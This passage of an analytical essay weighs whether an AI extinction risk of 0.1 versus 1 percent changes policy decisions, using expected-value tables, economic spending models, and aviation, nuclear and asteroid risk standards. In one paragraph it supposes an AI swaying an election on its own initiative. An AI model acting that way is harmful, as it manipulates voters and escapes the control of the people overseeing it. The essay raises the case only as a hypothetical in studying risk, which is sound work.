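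The panel hadn't answered that question before, so its answers don't show how far those dates have moved. But panel members did rate AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months.

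Even the new forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and both groups' median forecasts for December were about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

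How much these earlier dates should raise a sceptic's estimate depends on why the estimate was low. Hadshar records that in the XPT's follow-up questionnaire, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. A forecaster who held both estimates must have given human-level AI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5 percent, because 22.5 percent of 1 percent is 0.225 percent.

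Suppose she now puts the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at about 60 percent, roughly what the LEAP experts' dates imply. Her risk estimate rises to at least 0.6 percent. If she becomes certain that it will arrive by then, her estimate reaches 1 percent. Better information about timing can't raise it further unless she also becomes more worried about what AI will do. She might well become more worried if human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, because that would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong.

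Even this may overstate the effect of timing, because the follow-up question wasn't limited to extinction from AI, and the superforecasters' median for all causes was already 1 percent in the tournament.

The sceptics of 2023, who mostly doubted the harm and not the timing, have less reason to move. What AI does matters more to them. Suppose one of them now gives a 30 percent chance, instead of 1 percent, that testers will find the three dangerous abilities by 2030. If her risk would be 1 percent after such a finding and 0.1 percent without it, her estimate today should be

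0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 percent.

That is more than three times her old estimate, but still well below one percent. A second alarming event, such as AI swaying an election on its own initiative, could raise her estimate further. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond to several such events together. The increases can't simply be multiplied, because an AI that could cause one of these events could probably cause the others.

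## Whether the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters for decisions

A sceptic who raises her estimate from 0.1 to 0.37 percent has nearly quadrupled it, but she may still have no reason to vote, donate or regulate differently. Whether she does depends on what anyone can do about the risk and how much it would cost.

### Removing a tenth of the risk

Consider a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the number of lives it saves on average is

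8 billion × risk × 0.1.

This average is called an expected value. At a risk of 0.1 percent it comes to 800,000 lives, although the measure would actually save everybody in one case out of 10,000 and make no difference in the rest.

The table shows the most that a government and a donor should each pay for the measure. The government is willing to spend $1 million for each life saved, and the donor could instead give to a charity that saves a life for about $5,000.

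| Risk without the measure | Expected lives saved | Government's limit | Donor's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | $8 trillion | $40 billion |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $800 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 in a million | 800 | $800 million | $4 million |

If the measure costs $500 million, the government should adopt it whether the risk is 1 percent, 0.1 percent or one in a million. If it costs $100 billion, the government should adopt it at a risk of 0.1 percent but not at one in a million. The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent changes the government's decision only if the measure costs between $800 billion and $8 trillion. For the donor, the range is $4 billion to $40 billion.

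Misjudging how much a measure reduces the risk matters as much as misjudging the risk itself. In a population of 8 billion, removing a hundredth of a 1 percent risk of everyone dying saves 800,000 lives on average, the same number as removing a tenth of a 0.1 percent risk.

### What economists would spend

US government agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

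In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to extinction. By this reasoning, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't think this shows that 4 percent was the right amount.

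His main case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. The first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and each further year's worth removes half of what remains. Jones gives no weight to future generations. He then calculates the best level of spending for different risks:

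| Extinction risk over about ten years | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0 |

By his formula, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk over the next ten years reaches about 0.24 percent. An estimate of 1 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, implies a risk of only about 0.14 percent over the next ten, so someone who held it would spend nothing under the formula.

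Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. He drew the risk evenly from the range 0 to 2 percent, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1 percent. Most of the zeros must therefore have come from runs in which the risk was higher but spending reduced it too little to be worthwhile.

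These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life the model uses. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model seems to count one year of spending instead of ten. Counting all ten would raise the break-even risk to about 2.4 percent, so the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk would be zero.

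That wouldn't make a 1 percent risk too small to act on. That result would follow from Jones's assumption that safety is extremely expensive, since a year of American GDP is about $31 trillion. A $10 billion programme that removed one hundredth of a 0.1 percent risk would save 3,300 American lives on average, worth $33 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion, a year. A 1 percent risk would justify spending that much, with ten years of costs included, only if the money were about three times as effective as in his main case.

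Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, examine a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that one of these threats kills at least 5 billion people in the next decade at about 1.85 percent. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

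Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, a deliberately low value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost even though they count only American lives.

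The package would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. But if the total risk were a tenth as large and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, far less than the cost. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks no worse than COVID-19.

The AI part, research on safety and governance, costs at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, it is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1 percent, the research has to cut the risk by about 1/650 to break even. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it has to cut the risk by about 1/65, which is still modest. If the chance is one in a million, even eliminating the risk wouldn't be worth $10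 billion.

### Limits for aircraft, reactors and asteroids

Governments already decide how much risk to accept from other technologies. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure must have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per hour of flight.

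Spread evenly over the roughly 650,000 hours until 2100, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction is about 1.5 in a billion per hour, and a 1 percent risk is about 15 in a billion. The FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times its limit, so if humanity were an aircraft, the 0.1 percent risk might pass and the 1 percent risk would not. But the FAA's limit is meant for aircraft that carry at most a few hundred people, and extinction would kill everyone.

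The FAA also generally expects manufacturers to do more than calculate a probability. They have to justify their data and assumptions and show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A forecaster's estimate of 0.1 percent would not meet that standard, even if her past forecasts had been accurate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. According to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a neighbour's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the reactor may add a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, which is far below a 0.1 percent chance of death.

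The regulator also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. At that rate, 100 reactors running until 2100 would have about a 0.7 percent chance of at least one large release. A regulator that wants to keep the risk of a regional disaster below that level would hardly accept the same risk of extinction without a very large benefit.

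Reactor engineers can at least test pumps and valves, yet in 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that estimates of a reactor's overall risk were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. How much safety to demand is also partly a political choice. In July 2026, Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reported that the commission had proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, while keeping its dose limits.

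Governments pay to search for dangerous asteroids at much lower probabilities of impact than they require before planning to deflect one. Space agencies start assessing ways to deflect an asteroid more than 50 metres wide if it has over a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). The search begins long before anyone knows of a threat. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes a $1.6 billion space telescope that will help find asteroids at least 140 metres wide. Congress wanted NASA to find 90 percent of these by 2020, but NASA had found only about 45 percent by April 2025.

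Asteroids of that size can devastate a region but not end humanity. Still, if it makes sense to search for them long before planning to deflect one, a government could reasonably fund research on AI risk even if the probability is too low to justify halting AI development.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected value gives strange results when the stakes can grow without limit. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save a thousand trillion lives in return. If someone thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, then by her estimate paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. If she doubts him more, he can promise more lives.

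Almost everyone thinks she should keep her money, but philosophers disagree about why. She could become more doubtful as the promise grows, so that a promise a thousand times as large seems at most a thousandth as likely. She could also put an upper limit on how much any outcome matters, or ignore very small probabilities.

The dispute matters for AI risk mainly when people count future generations. If humanity's survival would allow a thousand trillion people to live, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average. Even someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million could then conclude that almost nothing else matters. Defenders of this reasoning answer that future people's lives are as valuable as anyone's, and that even a small chance of losing them all is serious.

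Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could consistently base its policy on the astronomical number of people who might live in the future. Doing so could require cuts to medical care and pensions to pay for underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the world. They argue that the present generation's interests already justify most of the best precautions. At a risk of 0.1 percent, protecting the 8 billion people now alive is enough to make many measures worthwhile, without counting future generations.

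In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. A 0.1 percent risk of extinction is ten times Buffon's threshold, while David Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million is far below it.

People can get different results from this rule by dividing a risk differently. A 0.1 percent risk by 2100 is about 1 in 74,000 per year, so Buffon's rule would have people ignore it every year but take it seriously over the whole period. They could also split it into 20 kinds of disaster, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, and ignore them all. Any threshold, even a much lower one, can work only if everyone agrees on which events and periods to group together.

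The chance of a catastrophe also differs from the chance that one person prevents it. If 10,000 people contribute equally to removing a tenth of a 0.1 percent risk, each has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference. With 8 billion lives at stake, each still saves 80 lives on average, though acting on such a small chance sounds like Pascal's mugging. If all of them declined to help because their own chance was so small, an expected 800,000 more people would die.

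Even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, each worker's chance of preventing it would be only 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. A rule can't be right if it implies that nobody should work to prevent a disaster that is otherwise certain, so a threshold should apply to the group's chance of success. But contributions are rarely equal. The ten-thousandth researcher probably adds much less than the first, and may only repeat others' work. And if the risk is one in a million, the same 10,000 people together save only 800 lives on average, or one for every 12 or 13 careers.

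### Objections to acting on 0.1 percent

Sceptics reply that an estimate of 0.1 percent is a weak reason to spend money if the true figure could just as well be one in a million.

If a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent, her overall estimate is about 0.01 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save about 80,000 lives on average. A sceptic can answer that the 10 percent is also a guess. That is a good reason not to take much money from programmes with measurable benefits, but a weaker reason to refuse inexpensive research that could show whether the danger is real.

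Another objection is that nobody knows which measures would help. Researchers may be studying systems quite unlike the ones that would cause a catastrophe. If a measure could remove a tenth of the risk, but people have only a 10 percent chance of identifying it and then a 10 percent chance of carrying it out, on average they remove a thousandth of the risk. The expected number of lives saved, if the risk is 0.1 percent, then falls from 800,000 to 8,000.

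Those two chances are as uncertain as the risk itself, and adding more obstacles to an estimate can make any project look hopeless. It would also be odd to be confident both that AI will probably turn out safe and that nothing could have helped if it doesn't. A forecaster who expects ordinary engineering to solve most of the problem should probably expect extra engineering to have some effect.

Some policies could make matters worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would. If a policy has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by a tenth and a 45 percent chance of raising it by a tenth, it lowers the risk by only a hundredth on average. Learning whether the policy raises or lowers the risk would then be more useful than a better estimate of the risk itself.

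Precautions can also lead to deaths, because delaying AI could delay medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. If the extra year removed a tenth of the extinction risk, it would save an expected 8 million lives at a risk of 1 percent but only 800,000 at 0.1 percent. In this example, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if the risk is above 0.75 percent, so it is justified at 1 percent but not at 0.1 percent.

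That calculation treats all deaths alike, although extinction would also kill the young and prevent any future generations. The year might also bring little progress on safety. Jones reports that in his earlier work on growth and existential risk, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, another writer's extension of that work, allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

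### Decisions that need the figure

Whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 percent, governments have reason to fund a few billion dollars of safety research and adopt the cheap precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as accident reporting, if these measures reduce the risk even slightly. A measure that costs $20 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is too expensive at either figure for a government that will pay at most $1 million to save a life.

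Whether the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters can depend on who is paying. A $100 million programme that removes a thousandth of the risk saves a life for $1,250 if the risk is 1 percent and for $12,500 if it is 0.1 percent. The government should fund it in both cases. The donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should fund it only if the risk is 1 percent, so her choice depends on a distinction that forecasters can't reliably make.

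The figure also matters when deciding whether to pause AI development for a long time or spend several percent of GDP on reducing the risk. If a government thinks 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely, a $3 trillion measure that removes a tenth of the risk has an average benefit of $4.4 trillion, so the government should adopt it. But if the true risk is 0.1 percent, the measure will cost $2.2 trillion more than it is worth. Learning the right figure first would therefore be worth $1.1 trillion on average, if there were any way to learn it in time.

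A legal limit on extinction risk would depend on the exact figure more than other decisions do. If a law banned the release of any system with a 0.1 percent or greater chance of causing extinction, a company whose system posed a 1 percent risk could claim to comply, and inspectors could not prove it wrong. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is a better model, because inspectors can look for such failures without agreeing on the total risk.
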